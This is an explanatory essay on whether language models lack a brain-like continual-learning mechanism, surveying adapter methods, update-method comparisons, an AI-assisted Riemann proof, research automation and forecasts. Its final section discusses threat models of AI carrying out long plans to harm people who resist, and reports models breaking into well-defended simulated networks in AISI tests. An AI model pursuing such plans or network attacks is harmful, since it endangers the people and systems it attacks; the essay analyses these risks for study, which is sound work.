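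Byrnes answered that the textbooks already say a matrix transforms vectors. Alex replied that reinforcement learning could train a model to write for its own early layers, for example by finding analogies with things it already knows. The model could also learn to notice when an explanation wasn't working and try another. Problems that take longer to solve would reward this skill more. Alex agreed that models at the time were bad at it and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it.

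The dispute depends on how many steps a model needs to use a new concept once somebody has explained it as well as possible, which nobody has measured. People who have mastered eigenvectors don't go back to the definition of multiplication every time they use one. If a model with 96 layers can write an explanation that its early layers absorb in ten steps, it has enough layers left to combine several new ideas. If absorbing the explanation takes 90 steps, it has hardly any left for that. The millions of weight changes in Byrnes's Breakout example don't show how many steps this takes, because most of them are small corrections rather than new ideas that depend on earlier ones.

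A modest change to the design might also weaken Byrnes's argument. In 2024 Meta researchers published a method called Coconut, which feeds the network's final activity back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. This removes the 17-bit limit. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough internal state could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doesn't believe training would ever produce a practical way to do it.

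His other evidence is circumstantial. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and he thinks they wouldn't need to if models could learn new concepts as they worked. He also cites reports that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work is very original and struggle with large private codebases. These facts fit his theory but also have more ordinary explanations. A model may fail in a private codebase because nobody wrote down why the code is the way it is, which would also make the work hard for a new employee. He made the argument before most of the new mathematics that AI produced in 2026, which is a harder test of whether models are limited to the concepts they were trained on.

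GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights frozen, but the games are a smaller test of whether a model can learn new concepts. Byrnes could fairly answer that learning a game with a few rules is very different from learning a field in which each concept depends on many earlier ones.

### How far do notes go?

Developers have mostly left models' weights unchanged and improved their notes instead. Many AI products now save facts about the user and reload them in later conversations. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that these memories serve the same purpose as the summaries an agent writes during a long task, since in both cases a model writes a compressed message for a later copy of itself. The essay predicts that such memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It proposes rewarding a model during training when its notes help it succeed at later tasks, but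 the author had not tried this.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers whether such methods might be enough for every practical purpose, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings. That could well be true for jobs whose concepts are all in the model's training data. For example, an accountant's assistant that forgets a client's preferences needs a better way to store and look up notes, and Byrnes would agree. But this doesn't show that notes would be enough to develop a new science, whose concepts wouldn't all be in the training data.

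*Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a compromise in which a model improves its written instructions quickly while reinforcement learning changes its weights slowly. The instructions hold the details of the current task, so the weights don't have to. Across a range of reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the practice that reinforcement learning alone did. The weights also stayed closer to the original model's, so the model forgot less and was better at learning the next task.

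### What happens when developers change the weights?

A developer could continue training a model on the data it encounters in use. For decades the main objection was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a second task loses its ability to do the first. This happens because both tasks use the same weights, and the second task's data contains no information about which weights the first task still needs.

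*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has become a smaller problem. Larger networks forget less, as do networks with broad earlier training. Developers already put language models through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. According to the essay, current models are weakest at cumulative learning. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have practised an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new domain as efficiently as one might expect.

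Retraining is also slow, and Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, found a way to do something similar in under a second. Their method, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, builds on an older one called context distillation. One copy of a model answers questions with a document in its window, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without it. Training minimises

KL( p(answer | question, document) ‖ p′(answer | question) )

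where p is the first copy's probabilities, p′ is the second copy's, and KL measures how far apart they are. The second copy's weights therefore have to contain whatever the first copy got from the document.

Normally this takes a separate round of training for every document. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained another network, with 309 million weights, to read a document and produce the necessary weight changes directly. The changes take a compact form called a LoRA adapter:

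new weights = old weights + α × B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the size of the change. If the original matrix has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million values. An adapter with eight columns in B and eight rows in A contains only 64,000.

In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in long, irrelevant text. The small Google language model they used could read about 8,000 tokens at once. With an adapter made from the text, it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the network that writes the adapters had trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens. On a standard reading test, the model's score with an adapter was 82.5% of its score with the passage in its prompt.

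Later versions have applied the method to larger models and improved its accuracy. *Internalizer* (2026) applies it to a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. When the model was asked to reproduce unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, its first choice for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points higher than without the adapter. The developers had not yet tuned it for real tasks. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better answers than earlier adapter-writing methods, including on questions that combine several facts, but the model still does worse than one that can see the whole text. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines adapters from several documents into one of limited size.

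Byrnes called the Sakana work cool but said that it wasn't continual learning in his sense. He is right for a single document, because the formula trains the second copy to match a model that has the document in its window. If that model can't understand a linear algebra textbook, the adapter won't give the second copy a better understanding of it.

The method would be more interesting if applied one chapter at a time. A model might understand the first chapter in its context window because that chapter builds on things it already knows. An adapter could then move those ideas into the weights, so the early layers could use them when the model read the second chapter. Each round would give the model a fresh set of layers to work with, which Byrnes says frozen weights can't provide. A commenter on his post suggested a slower version, with ordinary training between rounds. Small misunderstandings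 might accumulate from one chapter to the next, and none of these adapter studies tests whether they do.

### Eight methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July paper from researchers mainly at UC Berkeley, compares eight ways of updating the same model, Qwen3-8B. In the first test, the model learned three unrelated tasks in order: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering biology questions. It had 500 training examples for each. The researchers measured forgetting by

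average of (final score on a task − score just after learning it)

taken over every task but the last. A negative number means that later learning damaged earlier skills. A second test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Others used company filings from successive years and chains of actions inside a web application.

| Kind of method | What it changes | Main finding |
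|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (GEPA, ACE) | Only the text the model reads | Learned fast, then lost much of the gain at the next task |
| Training on examples (SFT, SDFT) | All the weights | SDFT finished all three tasks at or above its starting level |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO, SDPO) | All the weights | GRPO was best at replacing outdated facts, but noisy rewards upset it |
| Compressed context (Cartridges, In-place TTT) | A small add-on, or temporary changes to a few weights | Little improvement on new tasks |

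The instructions that GEPA wrote raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model had moved on to biology. SDFT did better because it keeps the model close to its own earlier answers while it learns new ones. This also makes outdated answers harder to replace, and SDFT struggled with the changed facts. The paper calls this failure, the opposite of forgetting, "catastrophic memorizing". The poor result for Cartridges is less serious because the method was designed to make using long documents more efficient. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora, 2025) reports 26 times the throughput at the same quality.

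The paper concludes that instructions alone are not enough in most settings and that models need to change their weights. This partly supports Byrnes, but Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. A leading model might write much better notes and use them better. The methods that did best are also variants of training that developers already use, so if models do need to change their weights, that may not require a new discovery.

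None of the eight methods had to teach the model a new concept, because any large training set already contains plenty of text about finance and biology. Parth Asawa, a UC Berkeley doctoral student who works on tests of this kind, complains that people at AI conferences talk about how smart agents are but rarely about how much they learn.

### Sutton and Javed's alternative

Richard Sutton wants to end the division between training and use. In 2024 he and Khurram Javed argued that the world is so much bigger than any agent that no fixed set of weights can be right everywhere, so the agent should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in, as a person does after moving to a new city. In 2025 Sutton presented OaK, a design for an agent in which every part keeps learning for as long as the agent runs. The agent picks out features of its experience that seem important, sets itself the task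 of bringing them about, and learns a skill for each. It also learns to predict what each skill will lead to, so that it can plan.

An agent like this would suffer badly from forgetting, and the proposed cure is to give every weight its own learning rate:

change in a weight = its learning rate × error × its input

The program adjusts the learning rates too. A weight's rate rises if its recent changes keep going in the same direction, because the weight hasn't yet reached the right value, and falls if the changes keep cancelling out, because the weight is about right. Weights that hold well-established knowledge then barely change while the agent learns something new. If the world changes and the errors start pushing a weight in one direction again, its rate goes back up, so in principle the method could avoid catastrophic memorizing as well.

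Sutton published the basic rule in 1992. In 2024 he, Javed and Arsalan Sharifnassab added protection against steps that are too large and tested the new version on predicting rewards in Atari games. That task involves a much narrower range of knowledge than a language model has. The rule is also easiest to justify in networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, where each weight has a simple effect on the error.

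Networks that train for a very long time can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others trained an image network on 2,000 small tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Resetting a few of the least useful neurons from time to time prevented the decline. The simplicity of this fix suggests that at least some of the obstacles to lifelong learning in today's networks are engineering problems.

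### What experiment would settle it?

Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest test so far used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its context window, could translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later that year Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences and hardly any from the explanations of grammar, which makes the result less like learning a subject from a textbook. Learning a language also requires fewer new concepts than learning linear algebra, because a new language mostly has new words for familiar things.

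Historians and economists have begun to train language models only on old text. One family, Ranke-4B, includes a model trained on nothing written after 1913, so somebody could test whether it can learn quantum mechanics from a textbook. It would probably fail whether or not Byrnes is right, because it has only 4 billion weights, and models of that size do badly at hard physics even when their training data covers it.

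Removing linear algebra from a large model's training data would be expensive and messy. The subject runs through physics, statistics, computer graphics and the code for neural networks, and a model trained without that material might be bad at mathematics in general. Researchers could more easily invent a system of concepts in which each depends on the one before, write a textbook for it, and test models on problems that need the 2nd, 5th, 10th or 20th concept. If Byrnes is right about serial steps, a model with frozen weights should fail beyond a certain concept in the chain however long it reasons, and networks with more layers should get further. If Alex is right, more written reasoning should let the same model get further.

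The researchers should also train a second copy of the model on the textbook and its own worked exercises, and give the book to students. If the frozen model kept up with the students, Byrnes's prediction would be wrong. If the frozen model failed but the retrained copy succeeded, he would be right about context windows, but developers could fix the problem with methods they already have. The case for a missing mechanism would be strongest if the students learned the field and both models failed, even with plenty of computing power and exercises. A long invented chain would still be easier than real science in one respect, because somebody would already have chosen the concepts.

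## How do researchers judge whether a missing mechanism is the next step?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and nobody had chosen the concepts for this problem in advance. If present methods can do that, researchers can reasonably ask what a missing mechanism would add.

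AI may succeed at proving theorems because it lacks nothing important, or because proving theorems doesn't require what it lacks. If it lacks nothing important, developers can carry on much as they are. But if it does lack something important, it could go on proving theorems for years and still be unable to run a company. Studies of past progress and surveys of experts are hard to interpret for the same reason.

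### What Byrnes said in 2025

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicted that language models would never run ambitious projects without human help. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to illustrate how a simple idea can stay undiscovered. If that can happen in mathematics, everyone who studies the brain could have missed a simple learning method.

The illustration is right that the proof took 167 years to find, but the final stage took about six weeks. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Once AI is used in the search, an idea that people have missed for generations may be found quickly. That could also apply to the brain's learning method, if it has a distinctive one.

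Alpöge guided the work, so the prediction about ambitious projects hasn't failed. It is also hard to test, because a prediction that something will never happen can be disproved but not proved, and each year without a counterexample is weak evidence for it.

Very few people expected the proof so soon. In May, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* quoted the number theorist Alex Kontorovich saying "nothing is happening" on the problem. Forecasters on Metaculus were still predicting a proof in the 2040s in July, and predicted one around 2035 just before it appeared. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

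The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more careful when someone asked him, at dinner the evening before the announcement, whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved part of it. The hypothesis concerns the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians knew that, apart from some easy cases, the real part of each of these numbers lies between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that it is always exactly ½. AI had shown that it is never more than 3/8 away from ½.

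### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an easier version of the problem, which concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations don't have too many solutions. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. For example, x² counts as being zero twice at x = 0, because its slope is zero there as well. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros counted in this way. If there are *N* solutions and each one counts *m* times, then

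N ≤ d / m

so the more times each zero counts, the tighter the limit.

Repeated zeros depend on slopes, and there is no obvious way to take the slope of a whole number. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for whole numbers. He and Claude tried to imitate repeated zeros there with theta lifts, an existing technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each theta lift would achieve a little of what a repeated zero does, so they needed a chain of them. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, a suggestion Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". When X is a million, the chain has a thousand theta lifts.

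In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Some of the later steps belong to a branch of number theory that he had not mastered, so he can't have been giving Claude the answers.

### Did the proof need new concepts?

Tao had said in March that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are decades old, although Alpöge describes some of the ideas that brought them together as new. A language model trained on nearly everything written in mathematics has an advantage at finding connections. Inventing a new type of mathematics would be closer to what Byrnes thinks language models can't do.

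Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AI could not have done it alone. He described the proof as 250,000 pages long and hardly elegant, and said he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in it. On 25 November somebody posted a 76,000-line version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer. The original had 17 million lines, so most of its length was evidently unnecessary.

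Finding out what the proof contains will take longer. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claim that an argument counts as a proof only if it gives people insight, and that AI's proofs haven't done so. Even if we define "proof" that way, the theorem is still true, and an argument that nobody understands yet may still contain a new concept.

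Tao wants mathematicians to spend more time on what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining a result and replacing its first proof with the right one. Digestion would also be a good test of Byrnes's view. If mathematicians extract a new definition from the proof and start using it on other problems, a language model will have helped to form a concept that its training data didn't contain. They would still have to work out how much of the concept came from Alpöge.

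Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess. The comparison is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while models like Claude also write most of the code at the company that makes them. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. He thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook them at what may be the hardest kind of mental work.

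Marcus's better argument is that a model's mathematics can be checked formally. Lean can verify each step of a proof, and the model can draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people have written in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing like this. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods which rely on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. The prediction matters because anyone can explain a success afterwards by saying that the task didn't need the missing mechanism. That explanation is more credible from someone who said in advance which tasks would be easier.

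The philosopher Toby Ord makes the related point that there is very little evidence so far that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, without that ability. He was writing a week before the Riemann proof and meant the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, which OpenAI's system solved in 88 hours. Ord and Patel largely agree about what AI can do, but they disagree about how much it can achieve without the ability to ask such questions or open up new fields.

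The Riemann proof therefore counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's view, that language models get stuck as soon as the work is very original. But the models could still lack a mechanism that the brain has. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### How much AI research can AI do?

AI research is a more useful test because only some of its work has a clear score. For example, researchers can immediately measure how fast a program runs, but not whether a research project was worth starting.

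In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no help after a researcher handed over the task. Patel cites a similar estimate that Anthropic published in September, of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads".

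| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | under 1% (February) | over 26% (August) |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most | about $1,000 (start of summer) | over $7,000 (end of August) |

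OpenAI's success rate may not match its agents' abilities, because its researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rate will have risen faster than those abilities if the researchers have learned which tasks the agents are good at, and more slowly if they now hand over harder ones. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, but not what they get for the money.

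METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This gain is large but far smaller than the growth in the use of AI, which suggests that other parts of the work are slowing researchers down.

The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users. A missing mechanism doesn't obviously explain the gap, since writing code is one of the things language models do best. The agents may know too little about OpenAI's own systems.

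A missing mechanism would most likely show in judgement. In August, Baig, Joren and Benton released TASTE, a test with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model picked the same proposal as experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

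With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below chance could be bad luck. The difference between models and people is too big to dismiss as bad luck, and it didn't shrink during the months when AI got much better at mathematics.

Byrnes would expect this, because good judgement about research seems to come from years of watching projects succeed and fail, and he thinks frozen weights can't reproduce that kind of learning. A simpler explanation is that developers have had very little to train judgement on. A proof is either valid or not, but a research proposal may take a year to produce results, and experts often disagree about it.

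An experiment could help decide between these explanations. Developers could train a model to predict the outcomes of many thousands of old proposals, then test it on a field not included in the training data. If its judgement improved there too, the earlier models had only lacked practice. If it improved only on proposals like those it had trained on, that would be evidence that the models lack something people have.

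### What has driven progress so far?

If acquiring a missing mechanism is the next step in AI, it would help to know what the earlier steps were. Researchers usually compare two methods by the amount of computation each needs to reach the same performance. In the notation of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a new method has a gain of f(C) if

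performance of the new method with computation C / f(C) = performance of the old method with computation C

An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without each of the well-known improvements, such as a better procedure for adjusting the weights. Most made training less than twice as efficient. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gave 21.7, but a network that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design.

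The researchers then compared designs at different scales. Before 2017, the standard network for text was the LSTM, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Today's language models use the Transformer, which can look back directly at any earlier word. To reach a modest level of performance, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times less, and the advantage kept growing.

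When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of computation typical of notable AI models in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from a correction that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, after finding that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text. Because gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms:

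log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

So two changes account for about 88% of the improvement that the researchers could explain, and all the rest account for 12%.

In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, one author objects that this extrapolates trends from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. The largest network in the experiments had about 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. The author also thinks better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. The author's best guess for total progress in software, including data, is roughly tenfold a year, but this is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 50.

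Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from the effects of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a published collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and gave them ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They found that better text had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

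The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. The newer collections draw on the whole internet, and their makers use trained filters to pick out the pages that help a model most. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for big models, which have enough capacity to absorb a lot of low-quality text. They also point out that much of the research on model design made larger models possible, by keeping training stable and memory use under control, rather than making models more efficient.

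Both studies find that improvements in design have had a fairly modest effect since the Transformer arrived. They appear to disagree because Gundlach and colleagues give most of the credit to a change of design, the move to the Transformer. Patel and Han's comparison leaves out that change because it starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer.

Byrnes comes to much the same conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay he revised in February 2026. He estimates that since 2018 better learning methods have made training less than ten times as efficient, or about 30% a year. To check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests how the factor might break down:

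6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (engineering for particular hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. He wants to know whether researchers quickly get close to the best a given method can do, because this affects how suddenly he thinks brain-like AI would arrive. He isn't trying to forecast the progress of language models.

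The history of AI can support either side on whether a missing mechanism is the next step. One design change did more than all the others together, so it would not be surprising if another did the same. But developers got from GPT-2 to models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis by adding computing power, better data and reinforcement learning, without replacing the Transformer.

Researchers could overlook a missing mechanism if they test it only in small networks. The Transformer's advantage over earlier architectures is much smaller in small networks than in large ones. If a brain-like learning method behaved the same way, somebody might already have published it and moved on after an unimpressive small-scale test.

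Studies of this kind can show which changes reduced the computation needed to train language models, but not whether those models lack a mechanism. The gain f(C) has a finite value only if the old method can match the new one with enough computation, so it can't measure a mechanism that would let AI do something a language model could not do with any amount of computation. Byrnes also lists several important changes that these measures leave out, including tool use and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

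### What changed in 2026?

All of these studies stop before 2026. On 22 November OpenAI published a record of how well its models, after the first stage of training, predict unseen samples of the company's own code. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas suggest that the decline should have slowed, because each further reduction requires a larger increase in computing power.

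This acceleration counts against the idea that the current approach had run out of room and needed a new mechanism. It also shows that OpenAI did more than scale up. The company may have used better data, a steady supply of small improvements from AI agents, or a new design it hasn't published. If it was a new design, the acceleration would support the view that progress depends on finding new mechanisms. People outside the company can't distinguish these explanations using the error alone. Better prediction of code is also weak evidence about the abilities that Byrnes thinks are missing, such as learning an unfamiliar job over months.

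### What do researchers expect?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. About 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People who think current AI is missing something often cite this result.

The survey shows that most of these researchers expected new ideas to be necessary, but not what kind, so it supports the case for a missing mechanism less than it appears to. A respondent who expected a better kind of reinforcement learning to be enough could have given the same answer as one who thought AI needed the brain's own algorithm. The respondents also answered before most of the progress described here, and the question was about scaling up, whereas developers have also changed how they train models. In addition, people mean different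 things by AGI.

Patel used to be closer to this majority. He had argued for a year and a half that language models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them much less useful. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he said that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

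Mathematics persuaded him more than anything else. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models couldn't use their vast knowledge to connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. Now they were doing it all the time. Williams reports that in October OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once.

Patel thinks AI research suits language models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as solve problems, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can find out by trying it. He also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier because many already knew about its main ingredient. If Douglas is right, the biggest improvement in language models so far was the kind of connection that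 AI is now good at finding.

Patel still leaves open the possibility that something is missing, however. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He argues that AI can do AI research without the missing abilities, and that this research will then supply them. On this view, AI may well lack a mechanism, but people don't have to find it before AI research speeds up.

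Cindy Wu replied to Patel's essay, objecting that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague aims into something a computer can score without the AI learning to cheat. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text and how quickly an AI masters a new video game. He added that progress on one measure usually carries over to the rest. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

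This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes the missing ability would improve one of the scores AI researchers are trying to raise. If an ability matters mainly over months of work in one job, a short test won't detect it. The results of Gundlach and colleagues raise a further difficulty. If the benefits of the best ideas appear only in large models, AI researchers will need a lot of computing power to recognise those ideas, however many they have.

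Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts much of Patel's evidence but draws a different conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems in a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to expect that AI will automate research on the design and data of the current kind of model within two or three years. But he says this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". He expects experiments to become cheap and good ideas to matter more relative to good execution.

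Patel and Lambert mainly disagree about where a new idea would come from. Patel expects millions of cheap experiments to find it, while Lambert thinks those experiments will mostly improve existing kinds of models. The record fits both views, because AI has so far solved problems that people had already stated.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three other researchers to suppose that the world had no superintelligence in 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that AI might keep mastering whatever people turned into a test without the skills carrying over to real work, especially if nobody solved continual learning, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after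 about a month. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

O'Neill's version comes closest to the question about the brain. If today's approach is far from the best possible one, progress could level off well below what a better learner would achieve, even with a million tireless AI researchers refining it.

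Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel does. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI improving itself would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for the automation of all work was 2040. Readers can't infer much about a missing mechanism from either number. Someone could choose 2040 because the mechanism will be hard to find, or because data centres, robots and practice data all take time to build.

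Forecasts like these also deserve less trust because experts and prediction markets were years too cautious about the Riemann hypothesis. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, so we can't tell from this error whether they are also too cautious about fields without such checks.

Patel's suggested tests would be more useful than another survey, because people on both sides could say in advance what they expect. In one, developers would train an AI only on text from before 1700 and see how quickly it worked out general relativity. That seems too harsh, since Einstein had two more centuries of physics to build on. A 1905 cutoff would make it a fair test of whether a language model can form a new concept of the kind Byrnes has in mind, if developers could find enough old text to train a capable model.

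## Does dangerous AI need richer world models than today's systems have?

An AI might do a great deal of harm even if it could never rediscover relativity. LeCun has long doubted that today's systems could do such harm. When a researcher leaving OpenAI called in 2024 for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun answered that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

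People who share this doubt can argue from three premises:

1. To do large-scale harm to people who resist, an AI must carry out long plans.
2. Long plans need accurate predictions of people, institutions and physical things.
3. Current AI systems cannot predict these well enough.

If all three are true, AI can't cause such harm until it has richer world models than it has now. The argument doesn't establish how AI would get them. Ordinary training might be enough, or somebody might first have to discover how the brain builds its own.

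The third premise fits the weak performance of current models at office work and robotics. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 reports Beren Millidge's related point that an AI improving itself without people would have to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set a new goal, over and over for a long time without going off course. A long plan against human opposition would require much the same.

However, AI already predicts people fairly well in some settings. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did in nearly every experiment. Neither result involves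 predicting institutions, or people who have months to work out what an AI is doing.

The first two premises also have exceptions. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data, through updates to a Ukrainian accounting package. Within hours it had spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The hackers presumably didn't mean to hit Rosneft, so they did enormous harm while predicting the results badly. Accurate prediction matters most to an attacker who wants a particular outcome, such as staying in power, and much less to one who only wants to break things.

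### Attacks on computer networks

To break into a network, an AI has to predict how software will respond to its actions. This is fairly easy to learn because computers usually respond within seconds and in the same way each time, and a failed attempt often has few consequences. Language models have also been trained on an enormous amount of text about computers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also spent five months building a much better defended network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew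 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that it would always succeed, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would do this well less than one time in twenty. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, as a person would when working out how an unfamiliar system behaves. It had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks.

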